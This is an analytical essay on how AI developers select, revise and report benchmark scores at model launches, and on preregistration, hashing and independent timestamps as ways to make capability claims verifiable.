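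The human comparison also depends on whose results are counted. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but it sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed that level, which excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates the average human tester would score 48%. Sol's 38.3% is fairly close to that estimate but far below the ARC Prize baseline.

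### Scores that changed on launch day

OpenAI changed several scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after first publishing it, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. A Chinese summary of her article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), gives the times. OpenAI put the post online shortly after 2 p.m., took it down and later restored it. Copies in the internet archive from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. give Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%. The 5:20 p.m. copy gives a rate of 2% and also has different values for four other figures.

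TNW reports that the rate later returned to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a rival, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. TNW judges that most of the changes favored Astra, but not all of them did. Two Anthropic scores on a medical test went up, and so did one of Sol's cybersecurity scores, which made Astra's improvement look smaller.

OpenAI replied that most test results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of the performance users would get. It couldn't say why it had taken the post down, but denied that the scores were the reason. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that builds benchmarks, said scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to say what they changed.

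The archived copies show that OpenAI changed figures it had already published, but not why. The company's explanation fits some of the changes better than others. One rival's score fell by almost ten points and then regained half of them, so it moved by more than a few points. The hallucination rate moved by only 2.2 points, but that cut it roughly in half. Readers would need to know the size of the test to judge whether chance could explain that change, which would equal about two answers on a test of 100 questions and about 110 on a test of 5,000. TNW quotes Anka Reuel, first author of *Evaluation Cards*, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy, who found that Astra's system card "doesn't even include the number of test items".

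Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for the same model, according to TNW. This does not contradict OpenAI's 4.2%, because Artificial Analysis uses different questions and excludes correct answers from the denominator. A company could accurately label either figure "hallucination rate".

### Right once, or right every time

Launch scores usually show how often a model succeeds on one attempt, or on at least one of several. Willison notes that Astra's 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does, counts successes within four attempts. If the attempts are independent, the average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%. Allowing four attempts is reasonable for an analyst who can check each result, and the score is labeled with the number of attempts.

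A user who relies on an answer without checking it needs the opposite measure, which gives credit only if the model is right every time. Even small random slips lower that score noticeably. For example, a model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent tries gets all five right 86% of the time.

The drop can be much larger for agents on long tasks. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites a study in which an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single run and 25% of the time on eight runs in a row. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. It must therefore have done some tasks reliably and almost always failed others. A customer would want to know this, and neither figure shows it alone.

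GardenBench repeats about a hundred everyday questions each day instead of testing a model once at its launch. Over two weeks in August 2026, the three best models often changed rank order. If the gap between two models is small, a developer can take the lead by running the test on a good day, whether or not it chose that day deliberately.

### Which tests a launch includes

Developers also decide which benchmarks to leave out. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a study of how well AI agents design software, counted 26 coding benchmarks that developers had used in 39 major launches between October 2025 and October 2026. A company with a new coding model can therefore report a dozen of these benchmarks and still leave out more than half.

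Developers can have good reason to drop a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for example, no longer separates the leading models, because the best score has risen from 4.4% at first to 97% in September 2026. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found that the developers of four leading models no longer reported MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, still reports both, with scores of 90.6% and 98.6%. Its model scored 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, while the best of the four scored 64.7%, so a reader who saw only the MMLU and MATH-500 scores might overestimate how close it is to the leading models.

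Agarwal and Jain write that when a score is missing, the developer may not have run the test, may have run it without reporting the result, may have left it out for strategic reasons, or may have thought it did not apply. They do not choose among these explanations because there is not enough public information to do so.

OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of paid professional work, in September 2025 and reported that a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, had done best on it. Publishing that result gave readers a good reason to trust the test. A year later, according to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. TNW reports that in Artificial Analysis's own tests, Astra did worse than its predecessor on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. OpenAI may have left out a disappointing score, but any of Agarwal and Jain's explanations would also account for the missing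 result.

Some developers build the tests they report. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues point to BioMysteryBench, a biology test that Anthropic created and then featured when it launched Claude Fable 5. A company that writes its own test can match it to its model's strengths, even if it reports every result. The company may also know better than anyone what its customers need. Such a test is therefore most useful once outsiders have run other models on it.

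A developer's report can also omit a skill without anyone choosing to, because few benchmarks test it. *SLR-Eval* counted 26 benchmarks, and in 24 of them the model receives a finished description of what the software should do. In the study's own test, agents must find and repair flaws in such descriptions, and the best agent scored 0.447 out of 1. A developer could report all 26 benchmarks and still tell its customers very little about this part of an engineer's job.

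### When two parties report the same test

These cases are the ones that attracted complaints, so they can't show how common the problem is. Measuring that requires surveys of ordinary reports. Besides looking at missing settings, Reuel and colleagues compared scores from different sources. They found 181 groups of results in which more than one organization had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%.

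Reuel and colleagues counted gaps in either direction, and many of the organizations were not developers, so that figure doesn't show that developers inflate their scores. They also set their threshold without allowing for chance. If two testers each drew their own 200 questions from a large pool, and the model's true score was 60%, their results would be more than five points apart about 31% of the time. Differences in harness and prompts would widen the gap further, even if neither tester was biased.

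The same study also found that scores differed by more than 5% in only 7.2% of all the model-benchmark pairs that more than one party had reported. Reuel and colleagues, as critics of headline scores, evidently had to choose a headline figure too, and the summary of findings in their introduction gives the 51.9%. They had a sound reason to prefer it, since it covers the results that are easiest to compare, and they report both figures.

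Missing information makes the disagreements hard to resolve. The maximum answer length was missing for 95.6% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For tests of agents, the two settings describing the agent's plan and limits were always missing. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Outside checks are therefore scarcer for agent benchmarks, where scores depend heavily on the harness.

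Dhar and colleagues found similar gaps when they tried to fill in their standard form from what developers had published. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found scores on 11 capability tests but could identify the metric for only five, and they found no safety results. For one version of OLMo 2, an open model, they could identify the metric for every capability score. A small developer can evidently report these details, so large developers can't easily justify omitting them on the grounds that they are hard to collect.

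### What a null result can rule out

The best evidence against widespread strategic reporting comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for it. The study estimates each model's ability from all its scores and puts models and benchmarks on one scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on that scale.

To look for gaming, the researchers divided recent benchmarks into nine on which at least one of eight leading developers had ever reported a score and ten on which none had. They then estimated each model's ability separately from each group. If developers tuned their models for the publicized benchmarks, or publicized only those on which their models did well, the estimate from the publicized group should be higher.

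It was higher by 0.12 units on average, about a fifth of a year's progress. The researchers then divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how large a gap would arise by chance. Random divisions produced a gap at least as large about 22% of the time on average, so the difference is not statistically significant.

The result makes it unlikely that developers' models are typically a year further ahead on publicized tests than on others. A gap that size would be over four times as large as the one observed and would probably have been noticeable. But a null result from 19 benchmarks doesn't prove that the true gap is zero, and the best estimate is still a small advantage on the publicized tests.

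This method would also miss some kinds of selective reporting. For example, one company might publicize coding tests because its models are good at coding, while another publicizes vision tests for the same reason. The study puts both sets of tests in the publicized group for every model, which dilutes each company's advantage. Because the method also estimates each benchmark's difficulty, tuning that raised every model's performance on a benchmark equally would make the benchmark look easy and produce no gap.

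Finally, the study examined the choice between benchmarks, while most of the disputes above concern choices made within one. It excluded systems built specially for one benchmark and did not compare developers' figures with outsiders' figures for the same test. Grok 3's 64 answers and Astra's two harnesses are outside its scope. Llama 4's special variant is too, unless a developer used such variants across many publicized tests. The study's data also end in 2025, before the GPT-6 models launched.

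### When a low score is the good one

In some safety tests, a developer benefits from a low score. When a company wants to show that its model can't help an attacker break into a network, the same freedom to choose settings can make the model look weaker than it is. Giving the model one attempt instead of 64, a short time limit or a harness that discards its reasoning would lower the score, and each choice could pass for ordinary caution. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured a dangerous ability, a report based only on the Standard harness would have shown GPT-6 Astra at 62.7%, when an outsider could get 99.9% with two documented settings. The most useful score for such a test is the highest that anyone has reached with a serious effort, reported with the number of attempts and the harness used.

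## Stating the claim before running the test

A developer that chooses its scoring rule and which score to headline before running a test can't tailor either choice to the results. A capability claim is preregistered if its author recorded the claim, the test and the scoring rule before running the test, with a date that outsiders can verify. Readers can then compare the announcement with the plan.

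### One claim, written out in full

The invented engineering company could have done this. Here is a plan for its next model, E-2, with a fresh set of questions.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | E-2, working alone, solves at least 60% of routine engineering calculations to within 1%. |
| Model | Build E-2-0114, the one customers will get, at its default settings |
| Tasks | 400 new questions, which an engineering institute will hand over on March 2 |
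| Harness | Version 3.1, with the prompt attached word for word. The model may run code but not search the web, and has 30 minutes per question. |
| Attempts | One per question. If the harness crashes, the team reruns the question once, and a second crash counts as a failure. |
| Denominator | All 400 questions, minus any that the reviewers find to have no correct answer |
| Grading | One mark for an answer within 1% of the reference value, otherwise nothing |
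| Near misses | No marks. The company will report how many answers were off by 1% to 5% and by 5% to 10%. |
| Review | Two outside engineers recheck all 400 answers without seeing the first marks. |
| Comparison | The company's previous model, on the same questions, with the same harness and rules |
| Headline metric | The share of questions passed at the first attempt (pass@1), in the opening paragraph and in every chart |
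| Expected range | 60% to 70% |
| Failure | Any score below 60%. The company will publish the score in the same place and state that the claim failed. |
| Earlier trials | Four prompts, tried on 50 old questions. The chosen prompt scored 66%. |

Suppose E-2 passes 251 questions, comes within 5% on another 88 and within 10% on 18 more. Its strict score is 63%, and the claim holds. Counting answers that are "correct or nearly correct" would raise the score to 89%, but the launch team can't use that as the headline score. The team can still mention the 88 answers that came within 5%, which some customers will find useful. The company decided whether an answer that is 1.2% off deserves half a mark before it knew which model had given one, so nobody has to argue about it now.

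Setting the failure line also takes some arithmetic. On a 400-question test with the line at 60%, a model whose true score is 65% will fall below it by chance about 2% of the time, and one whose true score is 55% will reach it slightly more often than that. A model whose true score is 62% will fail about one time in five. A company that finds this too risky can ask for more questions or make a smaller claim.

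A score above 70% would support the claim but show that the forecast was wrong. The questions may have been easier than expected, or some may have leaked into the training data. The company should investigate such a score as thoroughly as it would a score of 50%.

A developer can preregister a poor standard. The company could have registered a tolerance of 10% and featured the 89% score without departing from its plan, since a looser tolerance predictably gives a higher score. Preregistration stops a developer from featuring whichever score happened to come out best, but the developer can still choose the easiest measure in advance. Readers will at least see the tolerance in the plan.

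### Running the plan on a model that does not exist yet

A dated plan is little evidence that the plan came before the test if its author could already have run the test. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) address this problem for researchers who use language models to label data in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. These researchers can p-hack, or try different analyses until one gives a significant result, simply by rewording the prompt. Under the proposed protocol, they settle their method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released.

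To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues built two tasks in which the effect a dishonest researcher might want does not exist. In one, a model labels 100 peer reviews as human or AI-written. The reviews date from 2020, before the public had capable chatbots, so presumably none were AI-written. In the other, a model reads food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

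The 11 configurations varied the prompt, the randomness of the answers, and whether the model judged one item or ten at a time. One prompt included a hint that polished, generic wording could be a sign of AI. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or to pick the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The 20 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

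| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

Most of these results come from 14 models that already existed. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model after that date was xAI's Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

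The protocol removes the advantage of searching, but a bad method can still produce a false result without any search. In the food task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) crossed the 53% line. Configurations that crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next model 27% of the time, so finding a hack on one model gave almost no advantage on the next. The 24% rate is high largely because the line is low. A coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Searching gave some advantage in the review task, where successful hacks worked again 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all combinations.

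The simulated researcher gained a little by choosing strategically which configuration to register. When it registered the one with the most extreme result, or the one that had worked on the most models so far, the protocol still stopped at least 60% of the hacks. Thomas and colleagues also planted real effects in the food data, and these held up on a different model about as often as they did in a second test on the same model.

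A developer has its new model long before anyone else does, so a plan dated the day before launch wouldn't show that the developer wrote it before running the test. The developer could register the plan before it finishes training the model, or it could use questions that don't exist yet, as the engineering company did.

### Templates and forecasts

Vaccaro's template is for behavioral experiments with AI agents, but most of it would suit a benchmark test. Researchers state the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the limits on retries, how they will treat refusals, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. They also disclose their trial runs. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is acceptable, but the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it gave the expected pattern. Plans can have stages if the researcher writes the rule for moving between them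 beforehand, such as switching to harder questions if a trial run gives more than 90% accuracy. A developer would have to add a line stating which score it will put at the top of the announcement.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a longer protocol with six phases, from setting goals to the final report. Evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date, and later explain every departure from the plan. The protocol allows pilot tests after registration, which seems realistic, provided that evaluators document what they change.

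The expected range in the engineering plan is a forecast, and one could score developers on such forecasts. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organization GovAI, calls this a prediction evaluation. A developer submits its model and its own test results to a regulator, which builds a second set of tests of the same general kind. In a monitored setting where it can't run the model, the developer reads a detailed description of the new tests and predicts whether the model will pass each one. If its predictions are little better than chance, the developer probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations, and the regulator might demand more testing. Chan is not sure the exercise is worthwhile, because running more tests without the predictions might reassure a regulator just as well.

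OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes a forecast of this kind. Before training had finished, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extending a curve fitted to the results of smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI showed in a chart, and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI published the forecast together with the result, so readers could not verify that the forecast came first.

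*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) noted that no track records existed for predictions of AI capabilities. One good forecast would not establish a track record, but outsiders could start to compile one if developers published an expected range with every launch.

A developer's forecast of its own model's results would need a baseline. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared ways of predicting how 12 models behave across nine evaluations. On the one that measured capability, the average result of the other models predicted which subjects would be hard for a given model, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect). A rival could have made that forecast without seeing the model. Comparing the developer's forecast with one from Chan's control group, which knows only basic facts such as the model's size, would show how much the developer's inside knowledge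 adds. Asking the model itself is not a substitute, because models' direct accounts of their own behavior had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did, averaged over all nine evaluations.

No leading developer appears to preregister the claims it makes at launch. A company may well fix its criteria internally before testing, but readers can't tell whether it did. A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back small projects, reports that *Evaluation Cards* found no preregistration recorded for any of 635 benchmarks. The proposal's author also read all 29 published case studies from a Singaporean testing program and could work out the rule for passing in only three, although the program asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. The author wants money to build a registration tool and so has an interest in finding a gap. The proposal also includes the best objection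 so far, which came from an assurance firm whose assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing.

Official guidance is still tentative. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on a draft of voluntary practices. According to the Manifund proposal, the draft compares writing down criteria in advance with scientific preregistration.

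### What happened in psychology and medicine

Evidence for preregistration comes from registered reports. Before anyone collects the data for a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. Researchers reported support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

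The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the plan may not be its only cause. Psychologists may choose the format for hypotheses that they already doubt. The journal's promise to publish even a disappointing result also matters. A developer that registers a plan makes no such promise unless, like the engineering company, it commits to announcing a failure.

The evidence for preregistration without the journal's promise is mixed. Vaccaro reads the early evidence as encouraging because preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. But *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies without preregistration, and found that the preregistered studies had neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects.

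In medicine, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Registration is a plausible cause of the drop, because the public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Another is that ordinary treatment had improved, which left new treatments less room to do better. Registration also needs enforcement, because researchers can register one outcome and report another, as Goldacre and colleagues found.

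These studies all count findings that are either positive or negative, and a benchmark score is neither. The nearest equivalent would be a drop in featured scores once developers had to say in advance which scores they would feature, and nobody seems to have measured that. The drop would be about 5 points if developers had been picking the best of ten equally good, independent measures with 200 questions each, and close to zero if they already feature the same benchmark every time.

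### Exploration, speed, vague plans and secrecy

People discover many abilities by trying something odd, and critics worry that preregistered plans would discourage this. Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore as much as they like, provided they label the results as exploratory and confirm the surprising ones in a new, preregistered test.

Xu and Chen (2026) stated their claims before testing them across several studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?* In the second study, software searched for prompts that would help Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, answer questions about aging. The two prompts it found from a working starting point raised the score from 20% to about 54%. After seeing the outputs, Xu and Chen checked what constant answers, which ignore the questions, would have scored, and the result was also 54%. On one task, the model with the new prompts was answering "Yes" at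 least 94% of the time. This comparison was the most revealing in the study, but it was unplanned, so they labeled it descriptive and made it a formal hypothesis in their third study, which used other models and benchmarks. In that study, the prompts did beat constant answers on a test about financial news.

A developer can reuse most of a plan from one model to the next, which helps answer another complaint, that models change too fast for plans. The wait in Thomas and colleagues' protocol was also short, with a median of about 10 days between qualifying releases. Waiting for a newer model without a plan would not have given the same protection, because four of the six models released after their registration still had at least one configuration that worked as a hack.

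Unstable measurements are a more serious problem than new releases. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) registered a condition for using a language model as a judge: its rankings had to agree 99% of the time when they sent identical requests again the next day. The rankings agreed 78% of the time, and the project never reached its scientific question. In a follow-up, repeats on the same day agreed no better than repeats across days, so a change of model overnight was probably not the main cause. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that the condition could not be met. Developers who use a model to grade answers should therefore measure the grader's consistency before setting a pass mark.

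Plans can also be too vague to rule anything out. "E-2 will perform strongly on engineering tasks" fits almost any result. One way to check a plan is to give it to an outsider with the raw answers and see whether they get the same headline score as the company. Thomas and colleagues similarly require their rule for choosing the next model to be precise enough for a third party to tell whether any new release qualifies. They found such a rule harder to write than it looks, because companies keep adding and retiring model families.

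A dishonest company could run the test, write a plan that matches the results and then announce its success. Vaccaro's template asks for the history of trial runs, but she concedes that people can lie about it and argues only that a written record makes lying riskier. That is a weak defense against a determined company. New test questions are a stronger one, because the company can't have run them before writing its plan. The company could also register a dozen different plans and cite only the one that matched the results. Thomas and colleagues point out that registries have some protection against this. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes every registration public after an embargo.

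Embargoes also answer much of the objection that developers need secrecy. A company may not want rivals to know about an unreleased model, and test questions lose their value once they are public. Researchers used an embargo for *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, a 2026 study of anomaly detection methods. They registered hashes of their files with OSF at four points in October 2026, kept the registrations private until the first version of the paper appeared, and then opened them. Tests of dangerous abilities may need longer secrecy. Barnett and Thiergart would exempt from publication anything that could alert malicious actors to new threats, and they want outside experts to assess developers' assumptions. A developer could likewise show its plan for such a test to an auditor or a regulator.

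### What a hash can prove

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and any change to the file gives a completely different string. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to find a second file with the same hash, or to reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its hash.

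The engineering company can therefore publish the hash of its plan in February, keep the plan private, and release it at the launch. Anyone can then hash the released file and compare. If somebody has changed the tolerance from 1% to 10% in the meantime, the hashes won't match. The company should also add some random text to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival who could guess the whole plan except the expected range could hash a version for every likely range until one matched.

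However, a hash contains no date. Xu and Chen froze the plans for their first three studies in a private repository and later published them with their hashes. They point out that a reader can confirm that the published file is the one they froze, but not when they froze it. The times come from their own records, which no outsider had seen. Nothing suggests that the times are wrong, but a team that wrote its plan after getting its results could present the same evidence. For the fourth study, they registered the plan with OSF, which recorded the time independently.

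Timestamps from Git, the program most software teams use to track changes, don't by themselves prove when a prediction was written, because Git takes the time from the user's computer and the user can change it. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) relies on these timestamps and argues that a researcher can't revise a prediction later without leaving evidence. That is true only if someone else has an earlier copy. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) is more cautious, listing file times from the researchers' own computer "as a record, not as proof".

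To get independent proof, a team can send the hash to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the time, or anchor it in the Bitcoin blockchain, which thousands of computers store. Either method shows that the file existed by a certain moment. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used Bitcoin for each step of its research. For three steps, the block came between 5 and 22 minutes after the first results, so readers must rely on the researchers' logs for evidence that the claim came first. The paper discloses this, and readers could have detected a false claim about it by checking the public timestamps.

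A timestamp shows the latest date the plan could have been written, but the reader also needs to know the earliest date the results could have existed. A team can establish that date by making the test depend on something that didn't exist when it filed its plan, such as a model released later or questions written later. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) used random numbers to assign its experimental conditions, and its plan received independent timestamps before those numbers existed.

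A timestamp can't show that a team followed its plan either. For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), the team deposited its rules with an outside archive before the experiment and promised not to look at any outcome until all 60 runs had finished. But its software evaluated each run as it ended, so outcomes were visible early. The team later corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448. The correction may have been entirely proper, but the safeguard could no longer rule out that the outcomes had influenced it. Xu and Chen, whose study had the best timestamp, also missed a planned safeguard. They classified this as a deviation only after they knew the results, and downgraded all the study's findings to descriptive ones.

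The tool in the Manifund proposal has the same limit. It hashes a file with nine fields, including the metric and the threshold, and gets an independent timestamp, but it does not yet have a standard way to link that file to the run that produced the score. The author asks for $13,000 to build that link.

### Publishing every run, or letting others run the test

A developer that doesn't want to preregister a plan could instead publish the result of every configuration it ran. If the company with 108 possible scores published all of them, readers could see whether the featured score was typical or the highest. They could also see whether the company had featured an easy measure, which preregistration allows, because the strict and loose scores would appear together. Publishing every result takes little extra work once the tests have been run.

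But readers can't check the word "every". A company that ran 108 configurations and published the best 40 would look unusually thorough. Thomas and colleagues make this objection to robustness checks in general, because whoever chooses the checks can choose favorable ones. Vaccaro notes that publishing the code doesn't help much, because others can repeat the final test but can't see the attempts before it. She proposes listing the configurations in advance and reporting them all. A study that planned to test three models and reports all three is much better evidence than one that tested six and reports the three that worked.

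The other option is to hand the test to outsiders, as First Proof did from its second round. NIST has started a program called the AI Technology Evaluation to do this. According to Defense One (2026), the program is voluntary, uses data that participants have not seen before, and starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Overview & Road Map v1.0* sets a long-term goal of hundreds of tasks, data sets and domains. An outside tester has no product to sell and can keep the questions secret, so most of the reasons to distrust a developer's own figures do not apply to the tester's results. But developers can stay out of a voluntary program if they expect a low score, or take part in several programs and feature the most flattering result.

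Outside testers also have to choose a harness, a time limit and a headline score, and they may choose badly. The arguments about the CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 harnesses began after the scores were public, when each side knew which answer it preferred. An outside tester and a developer could have that argument first, write down the settings they agree on and any they will report separately, and register these settings before the test begins.
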